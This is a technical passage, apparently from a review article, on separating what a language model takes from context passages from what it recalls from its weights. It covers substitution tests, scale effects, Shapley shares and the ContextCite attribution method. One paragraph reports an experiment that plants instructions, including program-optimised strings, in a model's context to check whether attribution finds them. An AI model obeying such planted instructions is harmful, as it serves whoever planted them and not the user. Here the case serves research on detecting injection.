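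Some questions needed only the newer material, some only the older material, and others one extract of each. For these last questions, the passages held part of the answer and the model had to recall the rest. All prompts also contained irrelevant extracts chosen to look relevant. A fourth set of questions had no answer in either source and tested whether the models would decline to respond.

The table shows the share of responses that covered the whole reference answer. Both versions of each model had also been fine-tuned on example questions.

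| What the passages held | Test questions | ChatGLM, facts not added | ChatGLM, facts added | Qwen, facts not added | Qwen, facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 60 | 38.3% | 33.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| Part of the answer | 140 | 7.1% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 22.1% |
| Only irrelevant extracts | 60 | 3.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

When the passages held the whole answer, adding facts to the weights did not help, as one would expect if memorised knowledge only supplies what the passages lack. When the passages held part of the answer, the number of complete answers rose from 10 to 28 for ChatGLM and from 14 to 31 for Qwen. The study's accuracy measure rose much less, from 52.1% to 53.6% for ChatGLM and from 49.3% to 57.1% for Qwen. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in retaining and retrieving the facts. The measure itself is probably another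 reason, because its formal definition accepts any response whose content is all in the source material, so a partial answer taken from the passage can count as accurate.

These results do not give an interaction contrast, because the researchers did not ask the partial-passage questions without the passage. The bottom row cannot replace the missing results because its questions are different. Arguably, both missing cells must be close to zero, because part of each complete answer postdates what the models had learned. The contrast would then be about 0.13 for ChatGLM and 0.12 for Qwen. Running the same 140 questions with only irrelevant extracts would show whether this is right. Even if it is, the contrast would not be evidence of cueing, since the passage and the weights each provided a different part of the answer.

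The figures probably also understate what happens when a model really holds the fact. Closed-book accuracy on the older material rose only from 13.3% to 38.3% for ChatGLM and from 15.0% to 43.3% for Qwen, so the training may have failed to store many of the facts. If it stored a share p of them, and the contrast is the same for every stored fact, then

measured contrast = p × contrast for a stored fact.

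With p = 0.5, a measured contrast of 0.13 would mean a true one of 0.26. The closed-book scores do not measure p, because they miss stored facts that the model needs a cue to recall. Even with all the relevant extracts in its prompt, ChatGLM gave complete answers only 42.1% of the time, so 20.0% is nearly half of the most it could be expected to achieve. The untrained versions may also have learned a little of the older material, because some of the example questions used in fine-tuning came from it.

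A more recent test reverses the roles of passage and memory. *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) hides a sentence about Albert Camus's favourite thing in a long text, then asks for the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. The model has to recall the author from its weights before it can find the answer in the context. Accuracy rose steadily with model size for Qwen2.5 but very little for Llama 3.1. However, the test does not vary whether the model knows the author. The text in this example also mentions another person's favourite thing, so a model that doesn't know who wrote *The Stranger* could be right half the time by guessing between the two. An estimate of f(context only) has to allow for such guesses.

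Models do not always combine the two sources when a problem requires both. Yamin and colleagues gave models problems that required combining a counterfactual premise in the prompt with stored facts, and the models often ignored the premise and answered from memory alone. A contrast near zero can therefore occur because the model failed to use the passage, even when the passage and the fact are related.

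### Changing the passage instead of the weights

The substitution test avoids the problem of removing a fact. The investigator changes the answer inside the passage and sees whether the model's answer changes with it. If a passage gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, the altered version might give Hamburg. The result means more alongside an ordinary removal test:

| When the passage gives a different answer | When the passage is absent | Most likely pattern |
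|---|---|---|
| The model gives the new answer | The original answer disappears | Supply |
| The model gives the new answer | The original answer remains | Redundancy |
| The model keeps the original answer | The original answer remains | Memory alone |
| The model keeps the original answer | The original answer disappears | Cue from the rest of the passage |

A pure cue contains no answer to change, so the investigator replaces the whole cue with another for the same fact. In the Nepalese example, the investigator could replace the list of kings with an account of the country's monarchy in the 1980s that leaves out the king's name. If the model answers "Birendra" with either text, but not with filler or a list of another country's kings, the name probably comes from the weights, because two such different texts are unlikely to contain the same accidental hint. If the model gives the name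 only with the original list, the test is inconclusive, since the list might contain a hint or might just be a better cue.

A model that follows an altered passage may still have known the original answer. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 PopQA questions, each preceded by one sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, although it had answered 52.0% of the questions correctly without the sentence. So for about half the questions, it dropped a correct answer that it could have given from memory. The removal test is therefore needed to tell whether the original passage supplied the answer or repeated what the model already knew.

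The conversation before the question also affects how often Claude gives the false answer. When an earlier turn contained Claude's own closed-book answer, Claude gave the false answer 85.1% of the time overall and only 71.7% of the time for the most popular third of the subjects. Quoting the closed-book answer in the same message as the false sentence had less effect, with an overall rate of 94.2%.

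The wording of the instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models gave the false answer every time when told to use only the document. When given the same false sentence but told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they gave the false answer between 6.1% (GPT-5.5) and 70.8% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. The study is a single-author preprint, and its one-sentence contexts are much simpler than retrieved passages, so the exact rates may not carry over. But the effect of the wording is large enough that a substitution test should use the exact instructions and conversation history of the system under investigation.

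A model may also keep its original answer because the replacement is absurd. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) identified answers that a model gave consistently across differently worded prompts while rejecting the alternative. It then tested the model with passages that supported or contradicted those answers, asking it to rely on its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with supporting passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones. An implausible replacement can therefore make a model seem to have memorised an answer more firmly than it has. Choosing replacements at random risks this problem, as in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where one replacement made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

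Traces of the old answer in the passage cause a similar error. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that automatic tools often fail to replace every mention of the original answer. If the model then gives that answer, it may have read it in the passage, but the investigator will attribute it to memory. To avoid this, they wrote biographies of 500 real people in a fixed format, so that a program could make the replacements reliably. In a RAG system, the investigator has to change the answer in every retrieved passage, not just the one the model cites. Otherwise the passages may disagree with each other, which is a different test.

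Results from one version of a model may not apply to the next. Goyal and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B while they trained it to follow instructions. The share of answers that followed false contexts rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. Prompt length also affects results. Fu and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a memorised answer despite a contradicting passage when more irrelevant text surrounded the passage, so the original and altered prompts should be about the same length.

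Even a careful substitution may create a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. If the original passage agreed with that memory, the test shows which source prevails when they disagree, but not how they combined when they agreed. Substitution is a good way to rule out memory alone or to detect supply, but it cannot replace the left-hand column of the table.

### Choosing a method

For a model available only through an interface, the best replacement for the left-hand column is a set of similar facts the model is very unlikely to have encoded. These can be facts from after its cutoff, or facts it fails to produce even with several cues. The investigator can then use substitution to check the answer in question. Such tests are cheap, since Jeripity Venkata's 9,970 requests to five models cost about $110.

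| Method | What it varies | Cost | Usable through an interface alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage or replace it with filler | Context | A few prompts per question | Yes |
| Sort facts by a closed-book test | Accessibility, not encoding | A few prompts per fact | Yes, but it hides cueing |
| Sort facts by a test with cues | Encoding, and other differences between the facts | 16 prompts per fact in Calderon and colleagues' test | Yes |
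| Search the training data | Whether the model saw the fact | Searching a very large collection of text | Only if the training data are public |
| Use facts from after the cutoff | Whether the model saw the fact, and often the subject | New questions for each generation of models | Yes |
| Train on random subsets | Presence of a document | 400 models per dataset for Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues | No |
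| Use existing matched models | Inserted texts or a whole subject | Running open models | No |
| Add invented facts | The fact, and side effects of training | One or more fine-tuning runs | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Edit or unlearn the fact | The answer or access to it, perhaps not its storage | A change to the weights for each fact, plus checks | No |
| Disable components | Recall of many facts, perhaps reading too | Finding the components and checking for side effects | No |
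| Change the answer in the passage | Context, with a new conflict | About a cent per short prompt | Yes |
| Replace one cue with another | Context, with the target fact unchanged | Writing and checking new cues | Yes |

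## Why the result depends on the scale, and when shares have no meaning

The size of the interaction contrast, and sometimes its sign, depends on whether the four cells of the two-by-two table hold probabilities, logits or some other measure. Two effects that add on one scale usually do not add on another.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use a 100 km drive to illustrate how a result can depend on the scale. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal increases in speed save different amounts of time.

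### The same answers on different scales

Suppose that a passage and a stored fact each multiply the odds of an answer by ten, where the odds are p/(1 − p). These invented figures show the result, using natural logarithms:

| Scale | Neither | Context only | Knowledge only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.81 |
| Probability | 0.0099 | 0.0909 | 0.0909 | 0.5 | +0.33 |
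| Logit | −4.61 | −2.30 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −4.62 | −2.40 | −2.40 | −0.69 | −0.51 |

The passage and the fact reinforce each other when their effects are measured in probabilities, partly duplicate each other in log-probabilities, and do not interact in logits. All three results are correct, because whether the effects add depends on the scale as well as the model.

This is the normal situation. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, and their effects add as differences in probability, then there must be an interaction in ratios of probability, and the reverse also holds. Merely reporting an interaction on some scale therefore means little more than that both factors matter. The invented examples from the first section show how much the scale can change:

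| Pattern | Contrast in probability | In logits | In log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 0 | −1.03 | −1.35 |
| Cue | +0.69 | +2.88 | +1.39 |
| Redundancy | −0.79 | −5.58 | −4.39 |
| Suppression | −0.70 | −3.47 | −1.73 |

Supply has a zero contrast only on the probability scale. The rises from 0.01 to 0.04 and from 0.90 to 0.93 are both 0.03, but the first quadruples the probability, while the second increases it by only about 3%.

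The right scale depends on the question, but probability is usually best for judging practical consequences. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 0.02 to 0.05 in one group of patients and from 0.04 to 0.10 in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. But 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second, and that difference matters to whoever distributes them. Similarly, a developer deciding which questions justify retrieval should count the additional correct answers.

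The case for logits, which ContextCite uses, is stronger for questions about how the model combines its sources. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. If a passage and a stored fact each add a fixed amount to the score of a one-token answer and leave the other tokens' scores unchanged, their effects add exactly in logits. But this argument covers only the model's last step, and the sources may have interacted before then.

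Effects can add inside a model without adding in its output. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age, and then asked for film recommendations. When a conversation hinted at two of these, the change in the model's internal activations was largely a combination of the changes each hint produced alone. The recommendations, compared by the meaning of the films' plot summaries, shifted 28–38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts. Both hints were in the context, so the experiment did not test memory, and a different measure of the shift might have given a different shortfall. Still, the result shows that additivity in the output and additivity in the mechanism need separate tests.

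### Interactions that rescaling can remove

The contrast for the cue is positive in probability, logits and log-probability, which makes it tempting to treat the interaction as independent of scale. It isn't. If someone asks the model repeatedly until it gives the answer, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. The cue table then becomes:

| Expected attempts | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
|---|---|---|
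| Passage absent | 100 | 10 |
| Passage present | 50 | 1.25 |

The passage saves 50 attempts if the model lacks the fact, but only 8.75 if the model has it. By this natural measure, the passage helps more when the model has no memory of the fact to cue.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out when this can happen. In experiments on human memory, psychologists measure the probability of a correct response but want to draw conclusions about something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information. If they know only that better information makes a correct response more likely, they know the order of the conditions but not the distances between them. In a two-by-two design, an interaction is removable if some strictly increasing rescaling of the outcome makes the effects add. Such a rescaling always exists when each factor raises the outcome whether or not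 the other is present. In the cue table, replacing 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.80 with 0, 1, 2 and 3 preserves the order and makes the contrast 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0. The interaction in the redundancy example can be removed in the same way.

An interaction is not removable if one factor reverses the effect of the other. Suppose a passage helps a model that lacks a fact to narrow down its guesses, raising the probability of an answer from 0.01 to 0.03, but lowers that probability from 0.85 to 0.15 in a model that has the fact. No increasing scale can turn a rise and a fall into equal changes. Such reversals seem to be rare, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable, two of them by eye because the articles had not reported all the necessary tests.

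A pure cue falls between these cases. Suppose it has exactly no effect where the fact is not encoded, so that f(neither) and f(context only) both equal some value a, and that it raises the probability where the fact is encoded. For any strictly increasing function g, the rescaled contrast is

g(f(both)) − g(a) − g(f(knowledge only)) + g(a) = g(f(both)) − g(f(knowledge only)).

The two terms containing *a* cancel, and the remainder is positive because f(both) is greater than f(knowledge only) and g is strictly increasing. The scale affects the size of the contrast but cannot make it zero or negative. In the suppression example, the passage changes nothing in the model that lacks the fact, so the same argument shows that the contrast is negative on every scale.

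Establishing that an effect is exactly zero is difficult. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions "borderline nonremovable" because failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none, especially when performance is so poor that small differences hardly show. The left-hand column of the table usually has this problem. If a passage raises the correct answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, a sample of 100 answers in each condition will probably contain no correct answers in either. Yet that is an increase of 2.3 logits, the same as going from 0.09 to 0.50.

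Token probabilities would reveal such a difference, but they have the opposite problem: almost any change to the prompt moves them slightly, so exact equality practically never occurs. A more useful check is to work out which scale would make the interaction disappear. In the cue table, that scale would have to treat the rise from 0.01 to 0.02 as equal to the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. The second rise is three times as large as the first in log-probability and five times as large in logits, so the scale would have to stretch small probabilities even more than logarithms do. The expected number of attempts needed to get the answer is one scale that does this. If nobody has a reason to measure the outcome that way, the interaction is reasonably secure.

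The contrast of 0.47 calculated earlier for GPT-5, from the study by Calderon and colleagues, also has the borderline form. Both cells without thinking are zero, so the contrast is positive on every increasing scale that can represent zero. But the zeros come from a pass/fail test, and the encoded facts may have been closer to passing than the others. If so, the two cells are equal partly because of the test's threshold.

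### Whether interacting causes have separate shares

People who ask where an answer came from often want percentages, such as 60% from the context and 40% from memory. Percentages are reasonable when the effects add. In the supply example, the passage contributes 0.89 to the probability and the stored fact contributes 0.03, whichever comes first. The effects do not add in the cue example, where the passage contributes either 0.01 or 0.70 depending on the order.

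Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that in cases of the second kind the causes have no separate shares. When two bricklayers share the work on a wall, a count of each one's bricks shows how much each contributed. But when one worker only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick does not show who built more of the wall. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and thought the nature-nurture dispute confused finding which of several alternative causes produced a result with analysing causes that produced it together. "Did the model read this or remember it?" is a question about which of two alternative causes produced the answer. It can be answered for supply, but it is the wrong question for a cue, because the model needed the passage in order to remember.

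*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) considers whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this because separate laws give the force from each source, and each force produces its own component of the acceleration. Nobody has comparable laws that fix the contributions of passages and stored facts independently of the answer, so their shares depend on the scores we choose. For the cue, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the passage one third of the rise and the fact two thirds. We chose those scores to make the effects add, but scores of 0, 1, 4 and 5 would do so equally well and give the passage one fifth.

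Researchers often avoid the problem by dividing up variation instead. An evaluation might switch retrieval on and off over many questions and report how much of the variance in the answers' probabilities is due to retrieval. Lewontin objected that such figures describe only the sample, since the variance due to one cause depends on how common the different values of the other cause are. The cue table shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that every question follows the table exactly, and that the passage is present in half of the prompts, whether or not the model has encoded the fact:

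| Facts the model has encoded | Variance due to the passage | Due to the stored fact | Due to their interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 58% | 37% |
| 50% | 29% | 44% | 27% |
| 90% | 78% | 13% | 8% |

The passage's share rises from 5% to 78% only because the choice of questions has changed. The model still responds to every prompt in the same way. The shares also do not predict what would happen if one source stopped varying. With half of the facts encoded, putting the passage in every prompt would increase the total variance from 0.109 to 0.152, because the encoded and non-encoded facts differ most when the passage is present.

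Lewontin concluded that geneticists should study how each genotype responds to each environment, and stop looking for better ways to divide the variance. The two-by-two table shows the equivalent responses for a passage and a fact, and its four numbers don't depend on how many questions of each type the investigator included.

### Dividing the total by a rule

One can accept Lewontin's argument and still want to divide the total. Partners who earn more together than apart have to split the profit somehow, even though no part of the extra profit belongs to either of them alone. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, considers every order in which the partners could have joined and gives each the average of what they add. With two sources, there are two orders:

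context = ½ × (0.01 + 0.70) = 0.355

knowledge = ½ × (0.78 + 0.09) = 0.435

The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.79. Equivalently, each source gets the effect it has alone plus half of the contrast of 0.69. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, show that this holds generally, with the Shapley value dividing each interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it. (With many passages, one can also credit the interactions themselves, as a later section explains.)

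Equal division is a sensible rule for dividing credit. Suppose a publisher and a model developer have agreed to share the revenue from each answer. They need two numbers with a fixed total, neither has a claim to more than half of what required both, and a rule that does not depend on order prevents arguments about who came first. But its fairness doesn't make it a measurement of how the model produced the answer. Someone who wants to change the answer needs different information, as these three tables show:

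| | Neither | Context only | Knowledge only | Both | Fall if the passage is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Additive effects | 0.01 | 0.365 | 0.445 | 0.80 | 0.355 |
| Partial redundancy | 0.01 | 0.615 | 0.695 | 0.80 | 0.105 |

All three cases give the same Shapley values, 0.355 for context and 0.435 for knowledge. Yet deleting the passage almost eliminates the answer in the first case and hardly affects it in the last. A user who saw only the two shares could not tell whether deleting the passage would be worthwhile.

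Enouen and Liu prove a more general version of this for SHAP, a widely used family of explanations based on Shapley values. They show that SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if those models contain no interactions. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish inputs that work together from inputs that duplicate each other. They suggest training a purely additive model on the same task and trusting SHAP only if that model is about as accurate as the original. For one passage and one fact, the check is easier because the investigator can look at the contrast before quoting any shares.

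The shares also depend on the scale. In the cue table, the passage accounts for 45% of the rise when measured in probability, 36% in logits and 32% in log-probability. Anyone who reports a percentage should therefore say which scale it refers to, since a ten-point difference between two methods may reflect only the choice of scale.

Reporting the interaction as a separate part avoids the arbitrary halving. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, use the same contrast to describe how two exposures act together. For the cue, the parts would be 0.01 for the passage alone, 0.09 for the fact alone and 0.69 for the combination. Three numbers are less convenient than two, but they can guide a repair. In a model that has the fact, the passage raises the answer's probability by 0.70, and removing the fact from the weights would eliminate 0.69 of that increase.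 If the answer is false, removing the stored error would therefore remove almost all of the passage's effect.

### Dividing information instead of probability

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, includes a separate term for what two sources provide only in combination. It divides mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two sources and an outcome,

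total information = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Each source has its own unique part, so there are four unknowns. An investigator can measure only the information from each source alone and from both together, so the method needs an additional rule. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two amounts that the sources provide alone. Synergy is then whatever both sources together provide beyond the larger of those amounts.

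They applied this to 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. They measured how much better a language model predicted the words of a claim when its prompt included one premise or both. On average, the premises provided 0.63 bits per token of redundant information, 0.32 of synergistic information, and 0.20 and 0.19 of information unique to each premise. Random pairings of premises and claims gave only 0.12 bits of redundancy, so the measure responds to related content. The claim with the most synergy, at 2.61 bits per token, was that keeping up a high pace is important. One of its premises said that avoiding sluggishness makes success more likely, and the other said that a high pace prevents laziness.

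Goodall and colleagues interpret the positive average synergy as evidence that two premises together provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. Their rule does not support this, because it counts anything the second premise adds to the better one as synergy, even if that is less than the second premise provides alone. They also calculated the information from both premises together minus the sum of the separate amounts. This score averaged −0.34 and was positive for only 32% of the claims, so the premises usually overlapped more than they reinforced each other. The score has the same form as the interaction contrast in log-probability, with base-2 logarithms, and would be +2 bits for the cue table.

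Both sources in that experiment were texts that varied from one example to the next, whereas the weights of a fixed model are constant. A constant has no mutual information with anything, because learning its value cannot reduce uncertainty about anything else. An investigator who studies one fact in one model and varies only the passage will therefore find no unique, redundant or synergistic information in the weights, even if the model could not have answered without them.

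The method can detect memory only if memory varies, either across facts, with some encoded and some not, or across models trained with and without the fact. The result then depends on how often the fact is encoded, as Lewontin's argument implies. Suppose again that every question follows the cue table and that half of the prompts include the passage. If the model has encoded half of the facts, the passage and the stored fact together provide 0.43 bits about whether the model gives the answer. Under the rule that Goodall and colleagues use, 0.20 bits are synergistic, 0.14 redundant and 0.09 unique to memory. The redundant part is an artefact, because the passage does not contain the fact and the rule reports redundancy whenever each source is informative alone. If the model has encoded all of the facts, the total is 0.40 bits, and the method attributes all of it uniquely to the passage, although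 the passage is still only a cue.

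## What ContextCite measures and which interactions it misses

ContextCite gives every passage in a prompt a score that estimates how much the passage raises the logit of the answer's probability in one model, averaged over random selections of the other passages. The score is closer to an average effect than to a share of responsibility for the answer. Averaging hides interactions between passages. The scores also miss interactions between a passage and memorised knowledge, because that knowledge doesn't vary within a single model.

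### How ContextCite computes the scores

ContextCite starts from a response that the model has already given. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the context into units, usually sentences, and then take five steps:

1. They make a set of shortened contexts, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
2. They put each shortened context in the prompt and compute the probability f of the original response. The model doesn't write a new response.
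3. They convert each probability to a logit, g = log(f/(1 − f)). A linear formula can predict any number, while probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, so logits are easier to fit.
4. They fit a linear surrogate model, which predicts g as an intercept plus the sum of the weights of the sentences present.
5. They report the weights as the scores and discard the intercept.

Step 4 uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty shrinks the weights and sets many to exactly zero. Ordinary regression needs at least as many ablations as there are sentences, but LASSO can work with far fewer if only a handful of sentences matter. The number of ablations it needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

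A weight of w means that adding the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e^w. A weight of 3 multiplies them by about 20, and a weight of 0.04 raises them by 4%. When a response is several sentences long, its probability f is usually tiny and the logit is almost the same as the log-probability, so the choice between the two scales matters mainly for short answers.

### How well the scores predict removals

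In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite found two sentences that accounted for most of the response. In a plot of actual against predicted logits, the points formed four clusters, for contexts with neither sentence, only one, only the other, or both. Removing both sentences had about the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear formula described the model well.

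Cohen-Wang and colleagues then ran two tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. The first removes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the statement falls. The second, the linear datamodeling score, uses new random ablations. It predicts the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, then calculates the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rank all the ablations in the right order.

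With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. It was less accurate at predicting the effect of removing individual words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do. Both tests check whether the scores predict what happens when someone removes text. Neither varies what the model has memorised. For the benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, the researchers kept only those that the article could answer, which favours cases where the context supplies the answer.

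In another experiment, the researchers inserted an instruction into a context, such as an order to mention a different topic, and selected cases in which the model obeyed. ContextCite gave the inserted sentence the highest score in more than 95% of these cases overall. Most of these cases came from Llama-3-8B, for which it did so in 90 out of 91. For Phi-3-mini, the rate was 90% for 20 handwritten instructions and 85% for 22 strings that a program had optimised.

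In one case counted as an error, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a genuine sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so the attribution was probably correct.

Planted instructions suit a linear method because one sentence changes the response by itself and no other sentence contains the same instruction.

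### When two passages work together

Suppose that two passages are relevant to an answer. In one case the model needs both to produce the answer reliably, and in the other either is enough. The answer has a logit of 3 (a probability of about 95%) when the model can produce it reliably, and −3 (about 5%) when it can't. ContextCite includes each passage half the time, independently. Without the LASSO penalty, a passage's weight is then the average logit with the passage minus the average without it.

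If the model needs both passages, the average logit with the first passage is 0, because the second is present half the time. Without the first passage the logit is always −3, so the first passage's weight is 3. If either passage is enough, the logit with the first passage is always 3 and the average without it is 0, so the weight is again 3. In both cases each passage gets half of the total effect of 6.

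| Passages present | Both needed: actual | Both needed: fitted | Either enough: actual | Either enough: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −4.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| First only | −3 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second only | −3 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The fit also looks fairly good. Every prediction is off by 1.5, so the squared errors add up to 9. The squared deviations of the actual values from their mean add up to 27, so R-squared, the share of the variation that the formula explains, is 1 − 9/27 = 2/3. If the model needs both passages, the actual values have ranks 2, 2, 2 and 4, and the fitted values have ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. This gives a rank correlation of about 0.82, which is the same as when either passage alone is enough.

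That figure counts the three equal values as ties. In a real prompt, small differences would break the ties, and if those differences were pure noise, the correlation would fall to about 0.61 in a large sample. Other sentences with additive effects would raise it again.

Larger groups are easier to detect because the linear formula fits them less well. When the model needs k passages jointly, each passage gets 1/2^(k−1) of the total effect D. The variance of the logit is D²(2^k − 1)/4^k, and the linear formula explains kD²/4^k of it, so R-squared is k/(2^k − 1).

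| Passages needed jointly | Weight of each, as a share of the effect | R-squared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The same figures apply if any one of the k passages is enough, because that case is the mirror image. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many passages contain the same information, and they advise checking the linear datamodeling score on a few held-out ablations. The table supports this advice for four or five copies, but with two, a user could easily accept the fit. Plotting the actual logits would be more informative, since they would fall into two groups instead of the four in the Antarctica example.

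Leave-one-out is the simplest alternative. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines a passage's leave-one-out score as the log-probability of the response with the full context minus its log-probability with that passage removed. The table below uses logits instead, so the numbers are comparable.

| How the two passages combine | ContextCite weight of each | Leave-one-out score of each |
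|---|---|---|
| Their effects add | 3 | 3 |
| The model needs both | 3 | 6 |
| Either is enough | 3 | 0 |

Leave-one-out therefore separates the three cases, but its scores can also mislead. If the model needs both passages, each gets the full effect, so the scores add up to twice the total. If either passage is enough, both score zero, just like irrelevant passages. An investigator can combine the two methods by removing the few passages that ContextCite ranks highest, one at a time. If removing a passage has a larger effect than its ContextCite weight, that passage probably works jointly with another. If the effect is smaller, another passage probably duplicates it.

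In an example from the ContextCite paper, Llama-3-8B was asked which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answered Steven Wilson. The four highest scores, between 1.46 and 1.82, went to sentences about the album and about Wilson's career. The scores do not show whether the model needed these sentences together or could have found the name in any one of them.

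Deleting sentences can also create an interaction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which three sentences state that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so the effect of the third sentence depends on whether the second is present.

Real documents often repeat facts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that for 19.5% of 154 questions about long documents, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location marked in the benchmark. They ran ContextCite with 128 ablations on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the fact appeared only once, the best-ranked block of text that contained it had an average rank of 2.7. When the fact was repeated, the marked block had an average rank of 13.0 and received about a third of the usual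 score. All the copies together scored about as much as a single location normally does, which is roughly what the derivation predicts for two copies.

Yuan and colleagues also masked text directly in four models. When the input contained a copy, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct after they masked only the marked location but became wrong after they masked every location they had found. Each percentage comes from only 25–32 answers, and the ContextCite rankings changed somewhat between 64 and 128 ablations, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

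### The interaction inside a passage's score

The interaction between a passage and the model's memory is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the fit. Let C be 1 if the passage is present and 0 if not, and let K be 1 if the weights encode the fact and 0 if not. The logit of the answer is then

g = a + bC + cK + dCK.

Here a is the logit with neither the passage nor the fact, b is the effect of the passage on a model that lacks the fact, c is the effect of the fact when the passage is absent, and d is the interaction contrast in logits. This formula fits any two-by-two table, so it assumes nothing about how the model works.

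ContextCite tests a single model. If that model encodes the fact, K is 1 in every ablation, and the formula becomes

g = (a + c) + (b + d)C.

The passage's weight is b + d, the sum of its effect by itself (b) and its effect that depends on the stored fact (d). The intercept is a + c, the closed-book logit. With one passage, the formula is a straight line through two points, so it fits perfectly however large d is.

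The invented tables from the first section give these values:

| Pattern | b: passage alone | d: interaction | b + d: ContextCite weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 6.79 | −1.03 | 5.76 |
| Cue | 0.70 | 2.88 | 3.58 |
| Redundancy | 6.79 | −5.58 | 1.21 |
| Suppression | 0.00 | −3.47 | −3.47 |

The cue gets almost three times the score of the redundant passage, even though the redundant passage contains the answer and the cue doesn't. A passage that raised the logit by 3.58 in every model, with no interaction, would get the same ContextCite score as the cue.

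ContextCite's own checks can't separate b from d, because K is 1 in every sample. More ablations would give a more precise estimate of b + d, and that estimate would still predict well on a held-out sample. Adding terms for pairs of passages, which SPEX estimates, would capture interactions within the context but not the interaction between a passage and memorised knowledge. Estimating d requires varying K, by one of the methods described earlier.

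The intercept would help as an estimate of the closed-book result, but it can be inaccurate for a long context. With 98 sentences, a random ablation keeps about 49, and almost never fewer than 35, so the intercept is an extrapolation far beyond the data. Interactions between passages also distort it. In the earlier example, the true logit without passages was −3, but the fitted intercept was −4.5 or −1.5. Asking the question once with an empty context takes little compute and avoids both errors.

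### Earlier sentences in the response

To find the source of one statement in a long response, ContextCite removes passages from the context but leaves the earlier part of the response in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then says he is 34 years old. If the context gives his year of birth, ContextCite will probably identify that passage as the source of the first statement. It may find no source for the second, because the year is still in the response when the passage is removed.

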